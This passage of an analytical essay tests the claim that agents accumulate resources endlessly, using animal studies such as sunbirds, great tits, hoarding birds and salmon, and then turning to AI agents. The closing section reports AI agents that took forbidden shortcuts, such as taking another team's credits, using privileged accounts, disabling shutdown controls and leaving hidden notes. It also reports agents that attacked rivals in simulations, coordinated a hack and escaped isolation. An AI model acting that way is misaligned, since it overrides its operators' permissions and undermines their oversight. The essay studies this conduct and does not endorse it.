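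Nonacs reports that kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used food patches less when predators were a greater threat or when other activities were more worthwhile, as Brown's rule predicts. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the amount of food left behind. If a patch seems safer the longer an animal stays, animals may leave different amounts in two patches that were equally dangerous at the start.

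Giving-up densities are helpful for testing the thesis because they measure how much food an animal will leave behind to avoid danger. A similar measurement is much harder to make for a company or a state. The mouse in the open would still benefit from the 61st seed, but not enough to justify the risk of getting it. Bostrom excluded this sort of downside when he described the agent that counts paperclips forever. The mouse's behavior counts against the claim that agents keep acquiring resources regardless of the downsides, but not against the more careful version.

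### Animals that have had enough

Schoener distinguished two ways efficient feeding might help an animal reproduce. An *energy maximizer* has a limited time to feed and does best by eating as much as possible in that time. A *time minimizer* needs a certain amount of food and does best by getting it quickly, so that it can do something else. Gill and Wolf (1978), in *Comparative Foraging Efficiencies of Some Montane Sunbirds in Kenya*, point out that time an animal doesn't need for feeding is available for other activities.

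Suppose the bird in the earlier example needs 20 bushes' worth of berries a day. If the bushes are 16 minutes apart, it has to forage for 12 hours. If they are 1 minute apart, a time minimizer can stop after 3 hours, while an energy maximizer that keeps going for 12 hours eats 80 bushes' worth. Both birds should still leave each bush after 2 minutes, because they benefit equally from eating quickly. We therefore can't tell whether an animal is minimizing time or maximizing energy from when it leaves a patch, even when the theorem predicts its behavior perfectly.

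A better test is to make food richer and see whether the animal eats more or stops sooner. White-bellied sunbirds, which live on nectar, took in about 0.31 grams of sugar a day per gram of body weight whether their nectar was weak or ten times as strong. They drank 30.3 milliliters a day of the weakest nectar and 3.3 of the strongest. *Avian nectarivores that breed in winter* reports that hummingbirds and honeyeaters also closely regulate their energy intake by adjusting how much they drink.

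These birds could have had far more sugar for the same effort and didn't take it. This is better evidence of a stopping point than any of the data on households or companies, where researchers mostly had to guess the target. Hummingbirds also spend only 5 to 30 percent of the day foraging, according to *Consequences of differences in body mass, wing length and leg morphology*, although some other nectar-eating birds spend more than 60 percent. Hummingbirds may spend some of their perching time digesting, so they can't necessarily eat more whenever they like.

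A defender of the thesis could reply that a small bird can't easily store food in its body because it has to carry its reserves in flight. If so, the sunbirds contradict only the prediction that agents accumulate resources under all conditions. The defender might add that a bird that minimizes its feeding time still gains free time, which is useful for many purposes. That is true, but the bird can't save up free hours, and it spends much of the time sitting still.

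Some animals also seem to care more about reaching a required amount than about their average intake. Suppose a bird can have either 8 seeds for certain or an even chance of 0 or 16. It should take the certain 8 if it needs 6 seeds to survive the night, but gamble if it needs 10. Stephens describes a 1980 experiment by Thomas Caraco and colleagues in which yellow-eyed juncos behaved much like this. Birds that were getting enough food to maintain their weight preferred the certain option, and birds that weren't preferred the variable one. An animal that only wanted the highest average intake would have had no preference.

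### When a territory is worth defending

Some animals drive others away from food. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), Jerram Brown argued that natural selection favors driving others away only when the animal gains more from having the food, nest site or mate to itself than it loses in time, energy, opportunities and injuries. He called a resource that meets this condition *economically defendable*.

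Brandt's cormorants catch fish at sea and can't defend their food however scarce it gets, so they defend only the nest and a few feet around it. Sage grouse could defend feeding areas but would gain nothing, because they have plenty to eat in the breeding season. A male guarding the area around a nest might also attract predators to the chicks. Males instead fight over small display sites where females come to choose a mate.

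Jerram Brown suggested that some birds may defend large territories even where food is plentiful, because birds without a territory can't breed. An aggressive bird would then leave more offspring than its rivals by keeping them out. This resembles human competition for status, since what the bird gains depends on others going without.

A 1975 study of golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya, also by Frank Gill and Larry Wolf, measured how much energy the birds use to defend flowers and how much they gain by it. The table simplifies their energy budget, based on the figures in Birds Outside My Window's *The Cheapest Way To Go* (2013). Defended flowers hold twice as much nectar as undefended ones because other animals haven't been drinking it.

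| Activity over 8 hours | Bird at undefended flowers | Bird with a territory |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 8 hours, 32 kilojoules | 4 hours, 16 kilojoules |
| Chasing rivals | none | 20 minutes, 4 kilojoules |
| Sitting | none | 3 hours 40 minutes, 6 kilojoules |
| Total energy spent | 32 kilojoules | 26 kilojoules |

Chasing is exhausting, but it takes so little time that the owner still benefits overall. It gets the same amount of nectar as the other bird in half the time and then rests, as a time minimizer would.

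The advantage disappears when nectar is plentiful. If a bird could get enough from undefended flowers in 4 hours, it would use 16 kilojoules on feeding and about 7 on sitting, a total of 23, while the territory owner would still use 26. On these figures, a territory has to save roughly an hour and a half of feeding to be worth defending. Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, summarizes the study's finding in the same way: defending a territory saved more energy than it used when nectar levels were low, and used more than it saved when levels were high.

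This is good evidence for the prediction that agents take from others when they benefit from doing so, because Gill and Wolf calculated the benefit from energy use instead of inferring it from the birds' behavior. It also shows that the prediction is narrow, since a sunbird has a reason to exclude its neighbors only when nectar is scarce.

Rufous hummingbirds come closer to maximizing. They migrate about 2,000 miles from the Pacific Northwest to southern Mexico, stopping in mountain meadows to refuel. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* describes how each bird drives other hummingbirds, hawkmoths, butterflies and bees away from its flowers. The bird also drains the flowers at the edge of its territory early in the day, before intruders can get to them.

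Lynn Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon (1983) replaced the hummingbirds' usual perches with ones mounted on sensitive scales, so they could weigh a bird each time it landed. They found that the birds made their territories larger or smaller by trial and error until they were gaining weight as fast as possible. When the researchers covered half the flowers in a territory with cloth, the owner expanded it. Even a bird trying to gain weight as fast as it can therefore has a best territory size, beyond which it would use more energy patrolling the extra flowers than it gained from their nectar.

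Hummingbirds that aren't migrating may behave differently. In Colorado in 1986, the biologist William Calder observed that territories were larger than usual even though hummingbirds were scarce and nectar was extremely plentiful. The males were probably trying to improve their chances of finding a mate. Measuring only nectar would not have shown why the territories were larger.

Migrating rufous hummingbirds gain weight at top speed for only a short time. A bird typically weighs about 3.3 grams when it arrives in a meadow, gains 1.2 to 2.3 grams in about a week, and then leaves its territory early one morning to continue south.

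## Body fat and stored food

Animals that spend the winter in cold places can keep reserves as body fat or hidden food. An animal always has its fat with it, but has to carry the weight. It doesn't have to carry hidden food, but other animals can steal it. Biologists have measured both kinds of reserve, and in a few cases they have seen what happens when the drawbacks of storage increase or decrease while the animal's goal stays the same.

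### Starvation and predation

Tits and chickadees are small birds that weigh 8 to 20 grams. A small body has a lot of surface for its weight, so it loses heat quickly. These birds can't feed in the dark, so on a winter night they live on fat they gained that day. This fat can be almost 10 percent of their lean weight, according to Brodin (2025) in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*.

Most small birds carry far less fat than they could, even though more fat would better protect them from starvation. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, explained this as a trade-off between starving and getting eaten. A heavier bird can survive longer without food, but it needs more energy each day, so it has to spend more time feeding where predators can find it. It is also worse at escaping an attack. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston reached a similar result in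 1990 with a different model. In a 1993 review, Mark Witter and Innes Cuthill listed the disadvantages of fat as higher energy needs, poorer movement and greater health risks.

A simple formula shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that a bird with *x* grams of fat has a daily risk of starving of 0.1*e*^(−*x*), and that each gram adds *p* to its daily risk of dying in a predator's claws. Its total risk is

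0.1*e*^(−*x*) + *px*.

One more gram lowers the risk of starving at a rate of 0.1*e*^(−*x*) and raises the risk from predators at a rate of *p*. The total risk is lowest where the two rates are equal, at *x* = ln(0.1/*p*).

| Risk added by each gram (*p*) | Best reserve | Daily risk of starving | Daily risk from carrying fat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.6 g | 0.1% | 0.46% | 0.56% |
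| 0.01 | 2.3 g | 1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

When fat becomes ten times as dangerous, the bird halves its reserve and accepts ten times the risk of starving. If *p* were 0.1 or more, the bird should carry no fat. Predation works like the carrying cost in the earlier calculation, and the best reserve is unlimited only if *p* is zero.

Being too thin is worse than being too fat. When *p* is 0.001, a bird with 2.3 grams less than the best reserve has a total daily risk of 1.23 percent, more than twice the minimum, while a bird with 2.3 grams more has a risk of 0.70 percent, a quarter above the minimum. A bird that can't judge its risks exactly should therefore carry somewhat more fat than the calculated best reserve.

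Lima's model predicts that birds will be fatter where food shortages are more frequent or severe, where it is colder, and where there are fewer predators. It also predicts more fat where food is abundant, presumably because birds can then fatten up with less time in the open. Snowfinches, which live high in the mountains, fit some of these predictions. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* found that their fat reserves peak in high winter, when food is scarce and unpredictable and predators are probably few.

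### Great tits without sparrowhawks

In the late 1950s, pesticides wiped out sparrowhawks, the main airborne predators of small birds, across much of central and eastern England. This created an accidental test of the trade-off, because ornithologists had been weighing great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, since 1947. *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, by Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, compared the birds' weights with the changing number of hawks.

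According to Brodin, the great tits gained an average of 0.9 grams when the sparrowhawks disappeared and lost the same amount when the hawks returned. That is about 5 percent of a great tit's lean weight. The hawks bred in Wytham again from 1973, and Geer found in *Effects of Nesting Sparrowhawks on Nesting Tits* that they took 20 to 25 percent of the tits during the breeding season.

The researchers weighed many of the birds repeatedly and saw individuals change weight, so the average didn't fall merely because hawks caught the fattest birds. Records from the rest of the United Kingdom showed the same pattern wherever sparrowhawks had vanished, and no such change where they had survived. A nationwide change, such as milder winters or more bird feeders, therefore can't easily explain the result.

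Birds elsewhere seem to have responded in the same way. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* reports that shorebirds and forest birds carried less fat in winter as birds of prey recovered from the pesticide DDT, which governments banned in the 1970s.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the downsides of holding a resource limit how much of it agents accumulate. Economists struggled to find an effect of interest rates on companies' cash, or of holding costs on governments' currency reserves. But the great tits carried less fat when danger rose and more when it fell, while their final goal, as biologists define it, stayed the same.

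Great tits put on only 0.9 grams when their main airborne predator disappeared, although rufous hummingbirds preparing to migrate add more than a third of their body weight. The tits could probably have carried more, so other drawbacks of fat must have held them back even after the largest one was removed.

### Dominant birds carry less

Willow tits spend the winter in small flocks with a strict hierarchy, in which dominant birds eat first. In a 1993 study that Brodin describes, Ekman and Lilliendahl put a perch on an electronic balance near feeders to weigh the same birds repeatedly. The dominant birds carried about 0.5 grams less fat than the subordinates, a large difference in a species that weighs 10 to 12 grams. When the researchers removed the dominant birds, the subordinates lost fat until they carried as little as the dominant birds had.

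Starlings did the same in a later experiment, according to *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (Nettle, Andrews and Bateson, 2016). *Testing the mass-dependent predation hypothesis* (2003) reports that blackbirds that find food faster have smaller winter reserves. But *Flocking propensity by satellites, but not core members of mixed-species flocks, increases* cites studies that conflict with the pattern.

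The willow tits with the most power over food carried the least fat. They can push others aside whenever they are hungry, so they depend less on a reserve, much as a company with a dependable credit line can hold less cash. Subordinate birds carry more fat because they might find the feeder occupied. Measuring only fat would miss the dominant birds' advantage, which is more reliable access to food.

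Experiments confirm that uncertainty alone can make birds fatter. In 1990 Ekman and Hake gave captive greenfinches either unlimited food or the same total amount at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the 11 birds gained significant weight on the unpredictable schedule. Starlings also gained weight when researchers took their food away for unpredictable periods.

*Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) describes four experiments in which starlings gained about 3 percent in weight within a week of losing reliable access to food. They ate about 13 percent less, so they must have used less energy. In a separate 19-week experiment, starlings on an unpredictable feeding schedule regrew their feathers more slowly, and their telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, shortened faster. The birds seem to have built up their reserves by putting less energy into maintaining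 their bodies.

Animals can respond to unpredictable food by storing fat only if they have food to spare. Starlings gained weight when an unpredictable schedule cut their feeding time by 29 percent, but lost weight in another experiment with a 40 percent cut. Zebra finches did not gain weight. An animal can therefore be least able to build a reserve when it most needs one, like low-income households that face serious risks and have almost no savings.

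### The insurance hypothesis in people

Nettle and colleagues asked whether people also store more fat when their food supply is uncertain, an idea they call the insurance hypothesis. They started with a model of an animal that uses 1 unit of energy each period and can eat up to 10 if it finds food. It is safe from starvation with 2 units in reserve, has an even chance of starving with 1, and dies with none. Each unit of weight also raises its risk of dying from other causes by 1 percent.

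The table shows when the animal should start eating, if it wants the best chance of long-term survival.

| Chance of finding food in each period | Reserve at which it should start eating |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 units |
| 80% | 4 units |
| 40% | 7 units |

An animal should have a target stock of fat that rises with uncertainty about finding food, much like a household's buffer of savings. Above that target, it should leave food alone and live off its fat. If it is certain to find food, it should keep only the minimum, however much food there is.

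To test the hypothesis on people, Nettle and colleagues combined 125 papers on food insecurity, which means being unable to count on getting enough decent food. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, asking people, for example, whether they worried about running out of food before they had money to buy more. The papers reported 301 comparisons of body weight between people with more and less secure access to food.

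| Group | Difference in the odds of high body weight for food-insecure people |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 21% higher |
| Women in high-income countries | about 50% higher |
| Men in high-income countries | 3% higher, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Children in high-income countries | 11% higher, barely distinguishable from zero |
| Everyone in low- and middle-income countries | close to zero |

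The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 40 percent of food-secure women had a high body weight, and the odds were 50 percent higher among food-insecure women, the share among food-insecure women would be 50 percent.

Poverty might cause both food insecurity and weight gain, but the link between them was only slightly weaker in analyses that adjusted for income and similar factors. Journals may also prefer to publish positive results, and when Nettle and colleagues corrected for this, the overall estimate shrank by about a third. More than half of the comparisons came from the United States.

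The hypothesis should apply to men as well as women, so the lack of a link between food insecurity and higher weight in men is a problem for it. Nettle and colleagues suggest that extra weight may have been a greater disadvantage for men during human evolution, because they traveled farther to hunt and fought more. In the model, an animal for which extra weight is very harmful barely responds to uncertainty. But such an animal also stays very lean, and men's weights around the world have risen as steeply as women's. Something other than food insecurity must have made men heavier, and it may explain part of the increase in women too.

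Men may also respond to food insecurity in a way that body weight alone doesn't show. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* cites a study that followed children over time. When the children became food insecure, girls gained weight without eating more, and boys ate less but kept the same weight. Both could have been using less energy.

People in poorer countries may want a reserve but be unable to build one, since their food tends to contain less energy. When Nettle and colleagues limited how much energy their simulated animals could take in at once, the animals often stayed below their targets, and the food supply predicted their weight poorly. In Trinidad and Tobago, food-insecure people weren't heavier than others, but they were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight.

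Newer evidence only partly fits this pattern. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity* found a higher risk of obesity among severely food-insecure people in an upper-middle-income country, with no significant difference between men and women. One survey can't overturn the combined result of 125 papers, but few of those papers came from upper-middle-income countries.

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to make some people's food supply unreliable for long enough to see whether they gain weight. Bateson and Pepper describe shorter experiments in which women who watched a video about future food shortages came to prefer foods with more energy. The birds are much better evidence that uncertainty causes animals to build reserves. But a starling that gains 3 percent is a poor model of human obesity, and the insurance hypothesis isn't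 a claim that obesity helps anyone survive today.

### Why hide food that others can find?

An animal that hides its food avoids most of the disadvantages of being fat. Willow tits can each store 50,000 or more seeds and other items in a year, far more than an 11-gram bird could carry. Brodin points out in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?* (2000) that hoarding birds can safely be leaner than other birds. They can stay light for most of the day and then eat from their stores late in the afternoon, before the long night.

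Some animals, called larder hoarders, keep all their food in one place and guard it. Others, called scatter hoarders, hide food in many small caches that they can't watch. Scatter hoarders suffer more from theft, according to *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers*, so it isn't obvious why they hide food at all.

In 1978 the biologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs argued that hoarding can evolve only if the hoarder recovers more of its food than other animals do. Suppose one bird in a flock of four hides 100 seeds, using as much energy as 10 seeds provide. If all four birds are equally good at finding the seeds, each gets 25, and the hoarder's net gain is 15. The whole flock is better off, but the three birds that did no work gain the most, so they will leave more offspring and hoarding will die out.

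Now suppose the hoarder finds 40 of its seeds and the others find 20 each. If we subtract 10 seeds for the effort of hiding them, the hoarder still has 30, more than any other bird gets, so hoarding can spread. This requires the hoarder's advantage over each of the others, here 20 seeds, to be larger than the amount subtracted for hiding, regardless of how much the flock gains as a whole.

Memory can provide this advantage. Brodin describes an experiment in which marsh tits hid sunflower seeds with a plastic cup over one eye. When they searched with the same eye covered, they found seeds at their normal rate. When the researchers moved the cup to the other eye, the birds did no better than chance. Each eye sends its signals to the opposite half of the brain, so the uncovered eye had no access to the memory.

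Clark's nutcrackers, which live in the mountains of western North America, remember where they hid seeds relative to landmarks such as rocks. Stanford University's *Finding Hidden Caches* reports that when researchers moved the landmarks, the birds missed their seeds by the same distance. However, Smulders (1998) concluded in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding* that hoarding could spread in groups like those of tits without any special way of finding the food again.

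Great tits and blue tits are closely related to willow tits and live through the same winters, but they don't hoard food. They range over larger areas than willow tits, eat almost anything, and are better at solving new problems. Great tits have learned to open milk bottles and to drum on beehives until the bees come out. In highly specialized hoarders, the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering places, is about twice as large relative to body weight as in birds that don't hoard. Brodin thinks a small bird can't support a brain that is very good at both remembering places and solving new problems.

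Storing resources is therefore only one way to cope with an uncertain future. A great tit that can find food almost anywhere has less need to hide some for later.

### Living with theft

*Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior* (Vander Wall and Jenkins, 2003) surveys earlier research and reports that thieves take between 2 and 30 percent of hidden food each day. The table shows how much would remain if thieves took the same share every day and the owner ate nothing.

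| Taken each day | Left after 10 days | Left after 30 days | Left after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | almost nothing |
| 30% | 3% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

At any of these rates, an animal that hides food in October will find little of it in January. Vander Wall and Jenkins suggest that small hoarders can tolerate this because the thieves also hoard, so the victims can steal from them in return. Suppose all four birds in the flock now hide 100 seeds each, and each still recovers 40 of its own. Each loses 60 seeds to the others but steals 60 from them, which leaves it with 100, or 90 after subtracting the effort of hiding its own. A bird that stopped hoarding could still steal 60, but it would do better to keep hoarding, so the arrangement doesn't depend on generosity.

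The measured rates of theft may be too high because researchers often put out food to attract animals or encourage them to hoard. *Are High Pilferage Rates Influenced by Experimental Design?* (Penner et al., 2013) asked whether this changes the animals' behavior. But even the lowest rate in the survey is a serious loss. *Pilfering personalities* (2024) describes losing 2 percent a day as unsustainable for an animal that doesn't steal in return.

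Widespread theft fits the prediction that agents take from others when they benefit from it, and dominant birds may steal more. *The effect of dominance on food hoarding* predicts that they will hide less food than subordinates and, if a harsh winter arrives unexpectedly, spend more of their time robbing them. The field experiment *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)* (2003) confirmed that subordinates hid food faster, but also found that all the birds hid more as conditions got worse and that dominant birds increased their hoarding the most.

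Theft is much rarer among the red squirrels of Kluane, in Canada's Yukon, which keep spruce cones in larders. *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrel* (2011) reports that under natural conditions only 14 percent of the squirrels stole, and they took just 0.3 percent of all the stored cones. The researchers also removed some owners to see which neighbors would raid the undefended larders. Younger squirrels with small stores seemed the most likely to steal, while those with full larders apparently had less reason to take even unguarded cones. If so, squirrels also stop stealing once they have stored enough.

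Theft is a carrying cost, but it doesn't always lead an animal to store less. Suppose a squirrel needs 1,000 seeds to survive a shortage 100 days from now. It can hide exactly 1,000 if none disappear, but it has to hide about 7,500 if thieves take 2 percent of the remaining seeds each day. In the earlier formula, a higher carrying cost always meant a smaller stock because the value of each extra unit fell gradually. An agent that needs a certain minimum to survive may instead respond to losses by storing more, until storing enough becomes impractical and it has to find another way to live.

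### More seeds than a bird can eat

Each fall a Clark's nutcracker buries tens of thousands of pine and other conifer seeds and digs them up in late winter and spring, when food is scarce. In years with many cones it buries more than it eats, according to *Clark's nutcracker forest community visitation*. Some birds die or leave the area before they can use their stores. Seeds left in the ground may grow into trees, and the whitebark pine depends mainly on nutcrackers to spread its seeds.

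The tree benefits from the surplus, but that doesn't explain why the bird would store so much. A likely reason is that a nutcracker can't know in the fall how long the winter will last or how many seeds rodents will find. It also feeds its young from its stores, so it needs enough for more than one bird. If running out means death or the loss of a brood, while storing an extra seed takes only a little effort, the bird should store more than it will need in most years.

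A nutcracker also doesn't have to carry the seeds it buries. A whitebark pine seed weighs more than a tenth of a gram, so 30,000 of them weigh over 3 kilograms, more than 20 times as much as the bird. It could never carry such a reserve as fat. The great tits, by contrast, adjusted their reserves by less than a gram. This difference fits Bostrom's condition that agents accumulate most when storage burdens them little.

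Nutcrackers come closer than most animals to having no stopping point, since they store more when more is available. But cones last only part of the year, which limits how many seeds a bird can bury. To find out whether a nutcracker has a target amount, researchers would have to give it unlimited seeds and time and see whether it ever stopped. A bird that kept going might not be calculating its needs. Evolution may have given it a strong urge to bury any seed it finds in the fall, because stopping early was much more dangerous than storing too much.

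### Salmon spend their reserves

Pacific salmon spend months or years at sea, feeding heavily and growing fat. They stop eating when they reach the mouth of their home stream to breed. *Kinorhesis* notes that almost nothing is known about how they switch off their appetite. They swim upriver on their reserves, spawn and die. Pink salmon usually complete this cycle in exactly two years, according to *Proteins journey*.

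The salmon burn fat to swim upstream and to produce eggs and sperm, and they break down their own muscle to get protein for spawning and for the features males use in fighting and display (*The potential impacts of migratory difficulty*). Male sockeye salmon use up nearly all their fat and a third of their body protein. In *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) report that species in the salmon family that breed only once spend more than 70 percent of their energy reserves on breeding, while those that breed repeatedly spend less than 60 percent.

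Whether a fish should hold something back depends on its chance of breeding again. Suppose that a female can lay 4,000 eggs if she uses everything and dies. If she keeps 30 percent of her energy, she lays 2,800 eggs and survives to breed again with probability *s*. If the same applies each time, she can expect to lay

2,800/(1 − *s*)

eggs over her life. With a 10 percent chance of surviving each time, that comes to about 3,100, so she should spend everything at once. With a 50 percent chance it is 5,600, and she should keep the reserve. The two strategies are equally good at 30 percent, the same as the share of energy she holds back.

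Pacific salmon are unlikely to make a second journey upriver because the first is so long and exhausting. Crespi and Teo, as described by Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, compared 12 species that migrate from the sea with seven freshwater populations. The fish with the longest and most dangerous migrations bred once and had the largest bodies and eggs. Freshwater fish that traveled short distances were smaller, put less into each breeding attempt, and bred repeatedly.

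Maturing sets off a surge of stress hormones that helps to destroy the salmon's body, so running out of energy isn't the only reason the fish die. *Reproductive Suicide* explains that in many animals that die this way, removing the organs that trigger the process can greatly extend life. Evolution seems to have favored fish that put everything into one breeding attempt over fish that save energy for a return trip they would probably never make.

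Salmon are clear evidence against the prediction that agents never stop accumulating resources. They build up reserves for most of their lives, then stop eating while they could still use the energy. A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that hunting in a river would take time away from breeding. That is probably right, and it fits the view that resources are only a means. A salmon has no use for leftover reserves after it spawns, and a foundation with a set closing date has a similar reason to spend everything.

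Biologists have reported about 5,000 animal species that breed only once and then die, or 0.5 percent of the million or so species with names. Other animals use up their stores to breed and survive. An Antarctic sea star uses up its energy stores while it broods its young for months without eating, and then takes two years to rebuild them. Adults of this species benefit from accumulating again because they are likely to survive after breeding.

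## AI agents and the limits of the comparison

A salmon stops feeding when it will soon have no use for more energy, and a great tit stays lean because fat makes it easier to catch. Software may not face these limits. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands or spending money. Most current ones rely on a language model, an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text. Bostrom expected an agent to accumulate resources endlessly if it could get and use them easily, lost nothing by holding them and had no equals. How far an AI agent meets those conditions depends on which limits on people, institutions and animals also apply to it.

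### Which limits would still apply

The cost of holding a reserve would depend on what the agent stored. Money is cheap to hold, and a copied file costs almost nothing to keep. Computing power is harder to store, because chips lose value quickly and an unused hour of rented processor time can't be saved for later. In the earlier calculation, cutting the holding cost to a tenth raised the best stock about tenfold but left it finite. An unexplained balance can also give an agent's owners a reason to investigate, much as the wealth of monasteries gave rulers a reason to seize it. The risk of an investigation is lower if people can't follow what their agents are doing.

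Thieves could take an agent's money or take over its computers, although copying a file leaves the original in place. Better security would reduce the losses. But theft is an unreliable limit on accumulation, because an agent that needs a fixed sum on a fixed date might respond by gathering more, as a squirrel might when other animals steal its seeds.

Many AI agents stop when they finish a single task, much like a foundation with a closing date. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of an AI with ten minutes left to complete a coding task, which might benefit from extra computers but may not have time to break into them. He sees no strong commercial case for agents that plan over unlimited periods, though some customers will want help growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Longer assignments weaken this limit on accumulating resources. A goal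 that concerns the world after the agent stops running would also weaken it, because the agent could then leave resources to a copy of itself, as a salmon puts its energy into eggs.

We can't assume that software will be impatient, since its patience would depend on how its developers trained it. Small differences in patience could matter a great deal. In Carroll and Shanker's model, a household with a flat income no longer had a savings target when it became slightly more patient. Even an impatient agent might invest in resources it could use within minutes.

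Whether an animal or an AI agent ever has enough depends on its goal. A sunbird needs about the same amount of sugar every day, and an agent booking a flight needs only enough money for the ticket. An agent told to earn as much as possible has no such limit. Even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips, Bostrom's example, could lead to endless acquisition if computing became free, but at any fixed price above zero the agent has a reason to stop.

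The strongest limit on accumulation by AI agents today is probably the owners' power to take resources back. An AI system can't legally own property, so any money it controls belongs to a person or organization that can close the account or switch the agent off. This limit fails if the owners don't know about the resources, can't reach them, or want to accumulate more. A company that borrows billions for data centers, for instance, is unlikely to object to an agent that makes it richer. A small balance also wouldn't prove that an agent had little tendency to seek resources, because it might have spent what it acquired. Managers of poorly governed American companies, for example, tended to spend cash quickly instead of holding it.

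Lastly, rivals of similar power can unite against an agent that takes too much, as Waltz expects states to do. People, companies and governments control nearly everything an AI agent might want. This limit would disappear if one system became far more powerful than everyone else, the case Bostrom had in mind. It would also weaken if many agents joined forces. In 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

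### Experiments with scarce energy

An agent that borrows a second computer to finish a job by noon is acquiring a resource for a task. If it keeps the computer afterward in case it is useful later, it is accumulating resources. Experiments on AI agents have mostly measured the first kind of behavior. They help test the prediction that agents will take resources from others, but provide little evidence about whether agents gather more than they need or when they stop.

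One exception is based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control the agents. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 by reaching an energy source, and could use 150 units to reproduce. It died if it ran out of energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but gave them no goal.

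When energy was plentiful, most agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced soon after reaching the 150 units they needed, while a substantial minority built up much more energy first. When the researchers capped the population at 60 in another version, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, but those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved like Simon's satisficers. The GPT-4o agents may have been looking for more energy, though exploring isn't the same as storing energy.

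An agent's actions could also differ from what it wrote. In an example the researchers published, an agent with 343 units and ten energy sources in view wrote that it was prioritizing "systematic energy accumulation," then stayed where it was.

Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. The instructions mentioned that an agent could kill another and take its energy. The table shows how often agents attacked, with and without a sentence telling them they were players in a simulation game.

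| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

One of the five peaceful models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials under the standard instructions. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had only six trials.

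The attacks fit the prediction that agents take from others when doing so benefits them, but five of the eight models never attacked under the same conditions. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they think the models picked up from human writing. If that is right, the models may be copying the habits of people who needed resources, without working out that resources would be useful. The evidence from animals and companies has a similar selection problem. The large effect of one sentence on GPT-4o also suggests that its behavior depended on how it interpreted its situation.

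### Taking what a task requires

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested ten models on more realistic office work in *Instrumental Choices* (2026). Each of the seven computer tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy normally prohibited. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team. In another, it could submit a job to a computing cluster through a privileged account it had no right to use. The other shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

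The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Each model tried each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 210 runs per condition. The table covers six of the conditions. We calculated four of the counts from the differences the researchers reported.

| Condition | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
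| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure fails | 37 |

The difference between 17 and 1 is some of the best evidence that language models acquire things because those things are useful, since permission was the same in both conditions. But raising the stakes made no difference, although one might expect an agent intent on its goal to break more rules when success mattered more. Results varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

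The models seem to have taken only what they needed. In one run of the budget task, GLM-5.1 tried the permitted measures first, was still 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500 from the other team. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 acquired resources at another team's expense, but it built no reserve. It had little reason to build one, because the tasks were short and the agents had no long-running memory.

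The incidents of summer 2026 were much larger in scale. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These agents took things that people hadn't given them. But to the extent that they did so to score better on their current tasks, the incidents are evidence that agents take from others, not that they accumulate resources without a stopping point.

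### The effect of instructions and training

Researchers have also used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios designed to bring out instrumental behavior. Its six categories include evading shutdown, hacking and self-copying, but not hoarding, so the test concerns the wider family of goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. A second AI model judges whether each response shows the behavior. The test records what a model writes in response to a scenario, not what it does over time.

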